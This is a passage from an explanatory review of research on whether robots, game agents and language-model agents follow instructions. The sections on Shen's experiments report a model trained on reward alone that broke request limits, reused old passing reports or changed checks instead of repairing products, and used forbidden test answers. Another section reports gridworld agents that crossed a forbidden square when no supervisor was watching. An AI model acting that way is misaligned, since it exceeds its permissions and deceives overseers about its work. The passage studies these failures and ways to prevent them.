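Chen and colleagues then tried to change the robot's choice of object directly. While the robot worked on one task, they replaced the internal state that its movement network reads with one computed for a different task, leaving the instruction and the real scene unchanged. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 when they left the original state in place, which shows that this state influences which object the robot goes for. The robot never completed the other task, probably because the replacement also cut the movement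 network off from up-to-date information about the scene.

π0.5 can retain information about an object's actual position even when it acts out of habit. Zhang and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much one part of a network's input draws on another. After an object moved, the attention from its name in the instruction to its new position was about 6.4 times the average across the image. In π0, it stayed near the average.

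The instruction can reach the movement network in π0.5 directly or through the parts of the network that process the image. The route through the image-processing parts helps to mark where the named object is. The researchers blocked each route in 200 trials with moved objects and used a strict count of successful reaches.

| Condition | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Both routes open | 29 of 200 |
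| Route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

The route through the image helped the robot find the object, while the direct route sent it back to the object's old position. When the objects were in their original positions, blocking the direct route made little difference, and the robot still reached its target in 199 of 200 trials. Both routes lead the robot to the same place in familiar scenes, so ordinary tests can't reveal that the direct route relies on habit.

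### Making the words count for more

If an instruction affects a robot's movement too weakly, one remedy is to amplify that effect. Fang and colleagues propose counterfactual action guidance, which compares the movement the robot would make with the instruction, a_c, with the one it would make from the images alone, a_u:

a = a_u + ω(a_c − a_u)

The number ω sets the strength of the guidance. At ω = 1 the robot behaves as usual, and larger values amplify the effect of the words on its behavior.

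Suppose a negative number moves the arm left, towards the cup it usually picks up, and a positive number moves it right, towards the cup in the instruction. The images alone give a_u = −1.0. Adding the instruction gives a_c = −0.2, a shift of 0.8 to the right, but the arm still goes left. Setting ω = 2 doubles that shift, so the result is −1.0 + 2 × 0.8 = +0.6 and the arm goes right.

Fang and colleagues obtained a_u in two ways. They either ran the same model with a blank instruction, which needs no extra training, or fine-tuned a second model without language. For π0.5 they set ω to 1.5. The guidance had the following effects on LIBERO-CF, in per cent:

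| π0.5 | Touched the named object | Finished the new task | Finished the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Guidance from a blank instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Guidance from a second model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

The rate of doing the old task fell much more than the rate of doing the new one rose. Even with the better version, π0.5 was more likely to do the old task than the one it was told to do. On the real arm, guidance raised the average grounding rate by 9.4 percentage points and the success rate by 17.2. But when told to pick up the left cup, the robot still went for the middle one in 7 of 10 trials.

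Guidance amplifies the difference between a_c and a_u, so it has no effect when they are equal. If both are −1.0, the result is −1.0 at any ω. This is probably why guidance helped OpenVLA-OFT so little. Even with ω at 3, the model finished only 2.1 per cent of the new tasks. A high ω also makes movements less accurate, and guidance can't add a skill the robot never learned.

In a model with an instruction shortcut, guidance can also strengthen the instruction's pull towards the object's old location. Zhang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, tested the blank-instruction version of guidance on π0.5. After they moved a can of soup, guidance reduced the number of times the robot reached it from 21 to 5 in 50 trials. The robot mostly went to the butter, which was now where the soup had been. Success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks also fell, from 96.7 to 87.7 per cent.

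Their own method, pathway-separated guidance, treats the two routes differently. It adjusts the direction v that the network predicts during flow matching:

ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

Here v_g is the change in v from the route through the image, and v_d is the change from the direct route. The researchers measure each by blocking the relevant connections and recording how the prediction changes. Suppose that right is positive again, v is −0.5, v_g is +0.3 and v_d is −0.6. The adjusted direction is −0.5 + 1.5 + 0.6 = +1.6, towards the object. If the two effects add up, the words as a whole contribute −0.3, so amplifying them together would push the arm further left.

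With objects swapped in the Object suite, this method raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, while success on the ordinary tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. But it was no better than the older blank-instruction guidance at finishing new tasks in familiar scenes. On three of the LIBERO-CF suites, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 18.2 per cent with their method, 17.9 per cent with blank-instruction guidance and 12.3 per cent with neither. Their method also didn't help with barbecue sauce, whose name did not reliably draw the network's attention to the right bottle.

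### Demonstrations that separate the cues

Changing what happens in training is the alternative to correcting a finished robot. *LangForce* keeps the original demonstrations but adds a term to the training objective:

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

This term measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction from the image once the movement is known. A movement that would suit any instruction in that scene doesn't make the guess easier. On four tasks in simulated scenes unlike the training data, the method raised success from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. However, the bound in *LangForce* implies that the term can contribute little if a scene always came with the same instruction.

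A few demonstrations of an alternative task can improve a robot's success at it. Fang and colleagues gave a real robot 20 demonstrations of the usual task and varied the number for each alternative. The robot never put a cup in a basket without demonstrations of that task, but it succeeded in 2 of 10 trials with one demonstration and 8 of 10 with two. The left cup was harder, and with two demonstrations the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, or 8 of 10 when guidance was added.

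Recording demonstrations of every alternative would be expensive, so Glossop and colleagues generate them from existing recordings. They do this for a robot that drives around buildings.

1. It finds points in a recording where the robot could have done something else, such as the end of a turn.
2. A model of images and text proposes another instruction for that point, such as going to a door on the left, and a simple command to match, such as "turn left".
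3. A small policy that understands only simple commands produces the movement.
4. The original image, the new instruction and the new movement become another training example.

The same view is now paired with several instructions and movements, so the robot can't tell from the image alone what to do. Human judges rated only about 70 per cent of the new labels as correct, but the extra examples roughly doubled success on 27 real navigation tasks. In a similar experiment with a robot arm, success also doubled when other objects were on the table. Without those objects, the extra training made little difference, since the robot could already tell from the image what to do.

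This approach works against the scene shortcut, but it does less to stop the robot from associating a word with one place. Preventing that requires training on the same instruction in scenes that call for different movements. Chen and colleagues tested this on a real arm by comparing 400 demonstrations recorded in one layout with 400 spread over four. They also tried training on matched pairs, with the same instruction in two layouts contributing to each update.

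| Training | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Four layouts, in matched pairs | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The number of demonstrations was the same each time, so the improvement came from their variety. In simulation, too, a gap of at least 34 percentage points remained between familiar tasks and those with swapped objects or new goals, even when training used all of LIBERO's original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them.

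The variety also has to be visible to the robot. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the camera image, and success on familiar tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent. The robot had lost the link between instruction and movement and gained no clear visual cue to replace it.

Even when this kind of training succeeds, its benefits transfer only partly. In simulation, Chen and colleagues raised average success with swapped objects from 36 to 59 per cent, but success on new tasks only from 21 to 28 per cent. Their demonstrations for the Spatial suite varied where a bowl had to go. After training on them, the robot wrongly used the old destination in 3 of 30 trials when the instruction gave a new one, down from 29 of 30. But all of these demonstrations involved a bowl, and the robot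 still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a different object.

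## How far do instructions govern the SIMA game agents?

The robots that ignored new instructions had mostly learned one task per scene. Video games offer more choices. In No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, a player standing beside their ship might mine, build, scan an animal or fly away, so the image on the screen is a poor guide to what they will do next. An agent that learns from recordings of such games therefore gains more by using the accompanying language.

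Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, used recordings of this kind to train SIMA, a DeepMind agent that sees the screen, receives a typed instruction, and operates a keyboard and mouse. SIMA learned by imitating people playing in commercial games and simulated research worlds, mostly on tasks that take less than about ten seconds. It never received a game's score, and Google DeepMind's announcement (2024) said the project "isn't about achieving high game scores". SIMA therefore has no training reward that could conflict with a command. But a command can still conflict with the habits SIMA learned from players, who were often trying to get ahead in the game.

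### How much SIMA needs the command

Abi Raad and colleagues also trained a version of SIMA that received no language in training or testing. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the version without language and 60 per cent for experienced human players. Roughly a third of SIMA's successes might therefore have come from doing something plausible for the scene, and the rest from following the words. By contrast, a robot model trained without instructions lost at most eight percentage points in three of LIBERO's four suites.

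The larger drop partly reflects how the researchers chose and scored their tasks. An agent that sees a knife, a cutting board and a carrot can guess the task without reading the instruction, so they tried to test several instructions from the same starting point. In the research worlds, an agent failed immediately if it touched the wrong object. In the commercial games, human judges failed any episode in which the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. Human players also lost marks under this rule, including one who was told to recharge a mining beam but opened the starship menu first.

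SIMA's failures are harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues recorded how often robots moved towards the right object but then failed the task. Abi Raad and colleagues did not record this for SIMA, so its 66 per cent failure rate includes both poor execution and failure to follow the instruction.

SIMA's ability to follow instructions also depends partly on guidance, applied when the agent runs, that amplifies the instruction's effect on the output. Fang and colleagues later tried the same kind of guidance on robots. Without this guidance, SIMA did noticeably worse in the research worlds, though still significantly better than the version trained without language.

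### Commands that come before the action

In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) describe a successor that starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Google language model. They trained it on gameplay mixed with ordinary text and images. The agent writes text, which a program turns into key presses and mouse movements. It can also talk to the user and write notes to itself.

Most of the gameplay came from people, and the researchers attached instructions to it in two ways. In the first, a person played freely and described their actions afterwards. In the second, a "setter" watched the game and gave live instructions to a "solver", who controlled the character.

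The second method ties words to actions more firmly, as an invented example shows. A character stands between a tree and a chest, and 95 of 100 people who play freely chop the tree. Even if every description of their play is accurate, a policy that ignores the descriptions and always chops the tree matches 95 of the recordings. If a setter asks for the tree and the chest equally often, that policy matches only 50. By the limit in *LangForce*, the words can contribute at most about 0.29 bits of information about the action in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

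Later descriptions can also miss what the player was trying to do. Someone crossing a field to reach a hut may pick berries on the way, and the walk may then be labeled "pick the berries". When a setter gives the instruction first, the solver turns, searches and stops because of it. Bolton and colleagues call the setter's instructions "more causally correct", but they do not report training one agent on each kind of data, so their results don't show how much the difference matters.

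Developers can also be more selective about which moments they label afterwards. *Lumine* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that plays the adventure game Genshin Impact. Its base version, which learned from gameplay without instructions, readily picked up nearby objects and fought nearby enemies, but it struggled to overcome its "behavioral inertia" when it had to leave for a particular place. The developers used a classifier to find points where human players switched from one kind of activity to another. They took four seconds of play around each point and had a language model write a matching instruction, which gave them 200 hours of training data. At these points, the player's current activity is least useful for predicting what comes next, so an instruction adds more information.

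SIMA 2's training included a smaller set of examples in which Gemini Pro, a larger model, added dialogue and reasoning to successful human play. Some contained several instructions in a row. The researchers also added steps with no action after completed tasks, to teach the agent to stay still. Ordinary recordings probably teach it to keep going, since a player who has gathered wood usually moves on to the next job. Because Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning after a person had already acted, SIMA 2 learned to produce plausible explanations for someone else's moves. Its own written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of why it acts as it does.

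### Rewards for following instructions

After training SIMA 2 by imitation, Bolton and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a starting game state, an instruction, and a check of whether the agent had carried out the instruction. The check serves as the reward rule r_g. The agent sees the instruction but not the check.

The researchers collected most of these tasks by placing people in random game states and asking them to suggest several things to do from there. The same view could therefore appear with different instructions and checks, so an agent that always did the most natural thing would often earn nothing. The researchers also ran the checks over recordings of human play to find moments when someone had completed a task, and paired each moment with a nearby game state as the starting point.

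Commercial games rarely expose their internal state, so the researchers evaluated SIMA 2 in them by writing programs that check on-screen text, pixel colours or the agent's key presses. The training checks are probably similar. Such a program can confirm that the agent gathered wood, but may not detect that it knocked down a fence on the way.

Bolton and colleagues added extra rewards to some tasks to improve instruction-following and what they call controllability, but they do not say exactly what behaviour was rewarded. One possible scheme would give 1 point for gathering wood and subtract 0.05 for each action after that. An agent that stopped at once would score 1, while one that took ten more actions would score 0.5. If the reward depended only on gathering the wood, both would score 1.

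Rewards for controllability make the contrast between rewards and prompts less clear, because they reward the agent for behaving like a prompted system. If this works, the weights encode the aim of following whatever instruction the agent is currently given, which resembles the pointer described by Hubinger and colleagues. SIMA 2 shows some signs of this general disposition. It can follow commands in French, German, Mandarin and even emojis, although its training in the games used only English. Like InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French, this ability comes largely from what the underlying model had already learned about language. The researchers give examples of it but no success rates.

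### What the success rates measure

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA, whether people or programs judged the results. It came close to experienced human players under the same time limits, although some tasks allowed only three seconds and the humans struggled with delays in the system. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), explains that SIMA's score comes from a new, much harder set of tests, so it is not comparable with the results published in 2024.

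Much of the doubling in SIMA 2's success rate probably comes from better play, so it does not mean the agent is twice as obedient. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded only 3.2 per cent of the time on automatically scored tests, and Gemini Pro 7.0 per cent. Both models can understand a command such as "gather wood", so most of their failures must have come from not knowing how to play.

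Three changes to the tests are more directly relevant to obedience. For some tasks, the text that signals success had to stay on the screen for several seconds, which favours an agent that stops when it has finished. Other tasks limited the number of actions the agent could take after completing them. In chained tasks, the agent received each new instruction when it had completed the previous one, and had to complete them all. If an agent has an independent 80 per cent chance of completing each instruction, it will finish about 51 per cent of three-instruction chains.

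The limit on later actions can catch mistakes like that of the robot that was told to put an apple on a tray and went on to add a banana. It can also catch an agent that succeeds by doing many things regardless of the instruction. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that agents may learn general routines that earn reward without connecting the words to anything. It tests its agent on a benchmark with over 900 instructions, and counts an attempt as successful only if the agent achieves what it was instructed to and nothing else. If an agent completed all ten of a game's possible achievements in every episode, ordinary scoring would give it 100 per cent on any request for one of them, while this rule would give it zero.

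Bolton and colleagues report SIMA 2's results by environment and type of skill, but not separately for chained tasks or for staying still, so it is unclear how many of the agent's remaining failures came from continuing to act for too long.

### When one model sets the task and another marks it

Bolton and colleagues then let SIMA 2 practise without human demonstrations in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not part of its training. One Gemini model watched the game and proposed tasks that seemed achievable, which SIMA 2 then attempted. A second Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and how directly. A score of 50 or more counted as success. SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts, and the first model could use the results to propose more tasks where the agent was weak.

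The researchers first tested the scoring with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or extinguishing a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

In this loop, the first model writes an instruction and the second judges whether the agent carried it out. Training rewards the agent only for satisfying the second model, even if its judgment differs from what the instruction said or was meant to achieve. If the second model counts a fire as out whenever no flames are visible, the agent could earn the reward by turning away from the fire, much as the simulated claw learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, which should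 make such errors less common. But the scores that rose in ASKA came from the same model that supplied the reward, so they can't show whether the agent had learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

A second experiment gives better evidence of real improvement, because its result would be hard to achieve just by exploiting a grader's mistakes. After practising on tasks that Gemini proposed, the agent received instructions from people and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

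For this experiment, the researchers told the first model to concentrate on skills that help a player progress in the game. The instructions therefore nearly always agreed with the game's objective. An agent trained this way might start advancing the game regardless of its instructions, and lose little reward by doing so. The experiment did not test for this.

### Commands that conflict with something

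Abi Raad and colleagues ran the most direct test of a new command against an old one on the first SIMA. In the research worlds, they gave the agent one goal and then interrupted it with another to see whether it would switch, much as in the XLand experiment. They do not report the results separately. SIMA 2's chained tasks are a weaker test, because the agent has already finished the old task when the new instruction arrives.

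SIMA 2 also faced conflicting instructions in a demonstration in which a user told it, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you." It then went left when told to go right and stayed on the ground when told to jump. When the user said it had been nice to play, the agent replied that it had not enjoyed playing.

In this demonstration, SIMA 2 worked under Gemini Pro, which looked at the recent video at intervals, sent instructions to SIMA 2 and kept a written summary for itself. SIMA 2 probably received only an ordinary command to go left. Bolton and colleagues note that, on its own, SIMA 2 tends to follow the immediate task rather than what the user said earlier. This could be because it gives priority to the latest instruction, or because the earlier one is no longer in its history, which is kept short so that it can react quickly. Repeating the earlier instruction with every new command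 would help to distinguish these explanations.

Neither SIMA paper reports a test in which the instruction conflicts with the game's objective. An experimenter could tell the agent to throw away its only axe, or to stand still while a wolf attacks. These would be counterfactual instructions, because players rarely do such things. Failures would be informative if the agent had already shown that it could drop an axe or stand still. SIMA 2's reinforcement learning did not deliberately include conflicts between reward and instruction either, because each check was meant to reward the agent for following the instruction it came with.

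Newer systems leave the same gap. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game-playing models, uses a prompt that requires every action to follow both the game's rules and the current task's instructions, but does not specify which takes priority. According to *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4*, Google's Genie 4, which generates interactive worlds, includes a Gemini model that divides goals into steps and changes its plan when a user intervenes. This describes a product feature and does not measure how often an old goal persists.

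Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes how four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon recently completed the game. They were told to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, and kept trying for more than 27 hours and through 605 deaths. A fifth agent watched for cheating. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* notes that the researchers documented only one run, on easy difficulty, and that the agents received structured information about the world that human players don't get. The run shows that agents can pursue a stated goal for a long time, but killing the dragon is also how people normally finish Minecraft. Telling the agents to reach the dragon and leave it alive would have shown whether they were following the instruction or the usual course of the game.

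## What happens when the reward pays for breaking the instruction?

The SIMA agents never had to choose between a command and a reward. Some language-model agents faced that choice in simulated office and software work, and training on the reward made them break the command far more often. How often they broke it depended on how long they trained, whether the reward depended at all on following the command, and whether they had ever tried breaking it.

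### When obedience is possible but pays less

In the earlier example, the robot is told to dry the floor without the white towel but is rewarded only for speed, which creates a reward-instruction conflict. Suppose the robot can earn at most 0.6 with the mop and 0.9 with the towel.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, defines such a conflict by two conditions. Let T be everything the agent could do in the task, let C be the part of T that respects the instruction, and let V be the reward measured from a fixed baseline. Then

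some course of action in C completes the task with V ≥ 0, and

max V over C < max V over the rest of T.

The first condition excludes instructions that are impossible to follow. If the white towel were the only thing in the house that could dry a floor, seeing the robot use it would tell us little about whether the robot prefers reward to obedience. The second condition excludes instructions that the robot can follow without losing any reward.

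Checking the second condition requires knowing the most an obedient agent could earn, which is hard to work out in a long task. Shen instead calculates an upper limit on the reward for obedience and then runs a violation that beats it. If no obedient robot can earn more than 0.65 and the towel violation earns 0.9, there is a conflict even if nobody knows that the best obedient score is 0.6. A violation that earns more than any obedient strategy could is called a certified profitable violation. Violations that gain the agent nothing, such as careless mistakes, do not count.

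### Two ways to earn more by disobeying

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on simulated workplace tasks. The text of these tasks stated their limits in both training and testing, whereas XLand's self reward-play rewarded agents for undoing a goal without forbidding anything.

In the API task, the model has jobs to complete. It can do the computing itself or send requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software doesn't enforce the limit, so the model can get more done by exceeding it. The reward accurately measures the work completed.

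Under a tight limit, the model made certified profitable violations in 12.5 per cent of attempts before training and 70.8 per cent after training on the reward alone. Its score for completed work, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.675 to 0.908 under the tight limit and from 0.834 to 0.999 under a generous one. A developer who measured only completed work would therefore have seen a clear improvement.

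In the validation task, the model must repair a faulty product and publish evidence that the product passes its checks. The reward depends on the published report, so the model can earn more by reusing an old passing report or changing the checks. Certified profitable violations rose from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48. Even in a version with wider permissions, actual repair fell from 0.926 to 0.208.

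The validation agent broke its instructions to do less of the job, so a better measure of the work would help in that task. It would not help in the API task, where the agent broke its instructions to do more of the job. The reward there already measured the work correctly but didn't depend on whether the agent stayed within the limit.

Training also produced violations in nine API tasks where the original model had never broken the limit in 36 attempts. The trained model broke it and earned more reward by doing so in 32 of 36. Shen compares such behaviour to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents crossed intended boundaries and reached Hugging Face's systems, but the comparison does not establish that reward training caused the incident.

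### How many conflicts does it take?

The model can learn to break instructions even when most training tasks contain no conflict between instruction and reward. Shen trained two copies of the model on the same tasks for the same length of time, one with conflicts in a quarter of the tasks and the other with conflicts in all of them. The first copy made certified profitable violations in 18.8 per cent of API attempts, and the second in 81.3 per cent.

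With more training, this difference disappeared. A model with conflicts in a quarter of its tasks broke the instruction in 47 of 48 attempts (97.9 per cent) after 128 updates to its weights. Models with conflicts in about half or all of their tasks ended at 95.8 per cent. Keeping conflicts to a minority of tasks therefore delayed the violations but didn't prevent them. The runs had different lengths, so these figures don't show that fewer conflicts lead to more violations.

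This makes sense if ignoring the limit doesn't reduce the reward in the other three quarters of tasks, where the limit is generous enough that an agent can send as many requests as it can use without exceeding it. If breaking the limit adds 0.3 to the reward for each task in the remaining quarter, the disobedient policy gets 0.075 more reward on average. That advantage is small, but training on the other tasks doesn't counteract it.

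It is less clear whether the model had learned to aim at the reward or had just acquired a habit of sending many requests. Shen tested it on new tasks with four different limits, each in two wordings. Under the tight limit in its original wording, the model made certified profitable violations in 38 of 48 attempts. When the instructions allowed no requests, it made such violations in only 2 of 48 attempts with the original wording and 10 of 48 with the other.

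An agent that simply aimed at reward should have broken the total ban too, because the same requests would still have worked and were worth at least as much compared with obeying. But the model completed only 0.332 of the work under the original wording of the ban. It seems to have learned to exceed an allowance, and only partly extended this to a ban, which had not been part of its training. The instruction still affected its behaviour, even after training had taught it to break many instructions.

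One example from another benchmark suggests the disobedience could spread more widely. A model trained only on the API task and a similar budgeting task wrote a prediction program that used test answers it had been told not to use. The original model's program left them out. Shen does not estimate how often this happened.

### Making disobedience cost more than it earns

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever the agent breaks the instruction. If V_s* is the most a violation can earn and V_c* is the most obedience can earn, obedience becomes the better choice when

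λ > V_s* − V_c*

The towel is worth 0.9 and the mop 0.6, so the mop is better only if the penalty on the towel is more than 0.3. A penalty of 0.2 leaves the towel worth 0.7, still more than the mop. Shen used a penalty of 1, which would make the towel worth −0.1.

The penalty requires a reliable way to detect violations. In these simulations, the software records every request, but a household robot would need a way to notice the towel. The penalty is also the same for one unauthorised request as for fifty, so an agent that has exceeded the limit has no further reason to hold back.

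These are the results for paired API tasks, where the jobs are the same and only the limit changes. Each comes from 48 attempts.

| | Original model | Trained on reward alone | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limit: broke it | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Tight limit: certified profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tight limit: finished without breaking it | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
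| Tight limit: work completed | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Generous limit: work completed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained with the penalty completed less work under the tight limit than the model trained on reward alone, but much of the reward-only model's extra work came from requests it was not allowed to send.

The results with the generous limit suggest that the penalty did not simply teach the model to send few requests whatever the instructions allowed. In one pair of tasks, the model sent 9 requests under the tight limit and completed 70.8 per cent of the work. Under the generous limit, it sent 17, completed all the work and broke no rule. In 93.8 per cent of attempts with the generous limit, it sent more requests than the tight limit would have allowed, without breaking a rule.

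The model also handled unfamiliar limits and wordings. Across all the new tests that restricted requests, it made 1 certified profitable violation in 288 attempts, compared with 135 for the model trained on reward alone and 10 for the original. When Shen gave each account its own limit, a rule absent from training, the model made 3 such violations in 96 attempts, compared with 75 for the reward-only model and 15 for the original.

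So the penalty, which is part of the reward, made the model more responsive to the text of the instruction. SIMA 2's rewards for controllability may do the same.

Shen then tried tasks in which the rules changed partway through. The agent prepares a product for release and gets a passing report, and then the owner changes the rule for checking it. The product is still correct, but the agent needs a new report before it can publish. On 32 such tasks, the model trained on reward alone finished without a violation in 53.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 89.1 per cent for the model trained with the penalty.

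The original model managed 67.2 per cent. Training on reward alone therefore made it worse at respecting a kind of rule that was not part of that training, while training with the penalty made it better. All three models completed all the work, so the difference did not come from skill. In a harder version, where the owner also withdrew permission to use an outside service and later restored it with new conditions, the penalty raised the rate only from 45.3 to 56.3 per cent. In both versions the new rule came from the same owner as the old one, so the tests do not measure how a model ranks instructions from different people.

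All these results come from one model with about 4 billion parameters. Shen expects stronger models to start out safer, but did not test whether reward training would increase their violations by more or by less.

### Reward can reinforce only what the agent tries

Reward training strengthens behaviour that the agent already produces at least occasionally. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how often the behaviour must occur for this to work, using small language models that learned from 9 million text games. In one type of game, a key usually opens a chest. The key fails by bad luck one time in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work.

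If 5 per cent of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This gives a probability of about 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. On the last attempt, the hammer is the better choice once that probability passes 44 per cent, so an ideal player switches after two failures.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer over the key 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two. Training lowered the first figure to 10 per cent and raised the second to 77 per cent. The reward moved the models towards the better choice in each case. It did not simply strengthen the habit of using the key, although the key won most games.

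The outcome changed when the researchers made early switching rare in the games the models first learned from. When it made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, the models didn't learn it in any of 90 training runs. The models even became less likely to use the hammer, because they kept earning rewards with the key.

The reason lies in how the training compares attempts. The method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce. A group can teach the model to use the hammer only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. If each attempt has a probability q of doing so, the chance that a group of N attempts contains a success is

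1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding these chances over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. When that number was about 35, the model had even odds of learning to switch. It learned to switch in about one run in ten when the number was 10, and in about nine in ten when it was 80.

Suppose 5 per cent of problems require the hammer, and each attempt at those problems has a 1 per cent chance of using it and winning. In a run of 102,400 attempts, groups of 4 would give about 50 successful groups, while groups of 256 would give about 18. Successful attempts are equally common at both sizes, but more of them fall in the same group when groups are larger, and a group with several successes counts only once. In the actual experiments, the agent learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4, and in 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

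Most runs learned the switch for all of the game's rules or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none of the nine rules tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some. The successful models had apparently learned to try the other tool after repeated failures, whatever the tools were.

The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method, and the models had at most 85 million parameters. The habit in the experiment also conflicts with evidence rather than with an instruction, since nobody tells the model to use the hammer. The same reasoning still applies to learning to disobey, because a model that never breaks its instructions during training cannot discover that breaking them would earn more reward.

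Shen's original model already made certified profitable violations in 12.5 per cent of attempts under the tight limit. In one of the main runs, it made eight attempts at each task. If violations had been equally likely on every task, about two thirds of these groups of eight would have contained at least one. The real share was probably lower, because the violations were concentrated in certain tasks, but the model still had many chances to learn that they earned reward.

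Disobedience may also be harder to remove than to prevent. Shen further trained a model that had already learned to break the limits. After training with the penalty, it still broke the API limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 after further training with the reward alone. The model trained with the penalty from the start broke it in only 4 of 48, though on a different set of tests. If all eight attempts at a task break the limit, the penalty lowers every score by the same amount and their relative scores don't change. The model then can't learn obedience from the penalty until it happens to obey.

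### Did the robot disobey if it pushed the can?

A reward can also lead an agent to abandon a demonstrated method that no instruction mentions. *RL-VLA³* (2026) cites several projects, including SimpleVLA-RL (2025), that train vision-language-action models with reinforcement learning after imitation learning. Suppose such a robot has seen only demonstrations in which the arm lifts a can and sets it down beside a pot. It then trains on a reward of 1 whenever the can ends up in the right place, and learns to push the can across the table instead.

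If the command was "move the can to the pot", the robot has obeyed it. Both the goal input and the reward rule specify only where the can should end up, so pushing satisfies them as well as lifting. The robot has abandoned a habit it learned in training, which is what a developer might want from reinforcement learning. It could make this change only if some of its attempts had nudged the can into place by accident.

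If the command was "pick up the can and put it by the pot", pushing the can breaks the instruction. Suppose lifting succeeds at most 80 per cent of the time and pushing succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Disobeying then earns an average reward of 0.95, compared with at most 0.80 for obeying, so the task contains a reward-instruction conflict. Pushing would be a harmless shortcut under a command that allowed it, so a video of the robot abandoning its demonstrations is not enough to identify a violation. The experimenter also has to check the command.

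The owner may also have wanted the can lifted for an unstated reason, such as to avoid scratching the table. In that case, neither the command nor the reward would include what the owner cares about.

### Games that never state the goal

The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games introduced in 2017, were built around such gaps. Some give the agent a visible reward and keep a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text. Their prompts listed the possible actions but left out the goal, so the agents had no stated instruction to break.

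In the game Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a square that the designer wants the agent to avoid. The visible reward penalizes crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always does. After reinforcement learning, a model with 14 billion parameters earned a visible reward of about 40 but a hidden score of about 25. Before this training, the models played badly by both measures and showed no such gap.

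In Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps, but the agent earns reward for crossing arrows along the track. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned them a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that had not trained on the game, completed laps and earned a visible reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42.

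Laps, the intended behaviour, therefore earned about as much visible reward as stepping back and forth. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the trained models never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce it.

Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what the Thinking model had scored without that instruction. The Instruct model had no reward training on the game, so the result doesn't show whether it would still follow a stated goal after such training.

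In another test, closer to that question, they added a prompt in Absent Supervisor that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question whether the obvious move was best. The model explored more at first, but once it had found the rewarding shortcut, it settled on the same route as before, with the prompt still in place.

### Losing instructions the reward doesn't mention

Reward training may weaken instruction-following even when the reward and the instructions don't conflict in the training tasks. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave language models 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added instructions, such as to answer in Chinese or to use no commas. A program checked whether the models followed them. The best of 23 reasoning models followed all the instructions in 50.71 per cent of cases.

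The researchers also trained four smaller models to reason about mathematics and tested them before and after. The reward depended on the correct answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Training | Followed every instruction | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Imitation of another model's solutions | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Imitation, then reward | 7.62 | 32.82 |
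| Reward alone | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reward, with a small bonus for format | 14.52 | 24.80 |

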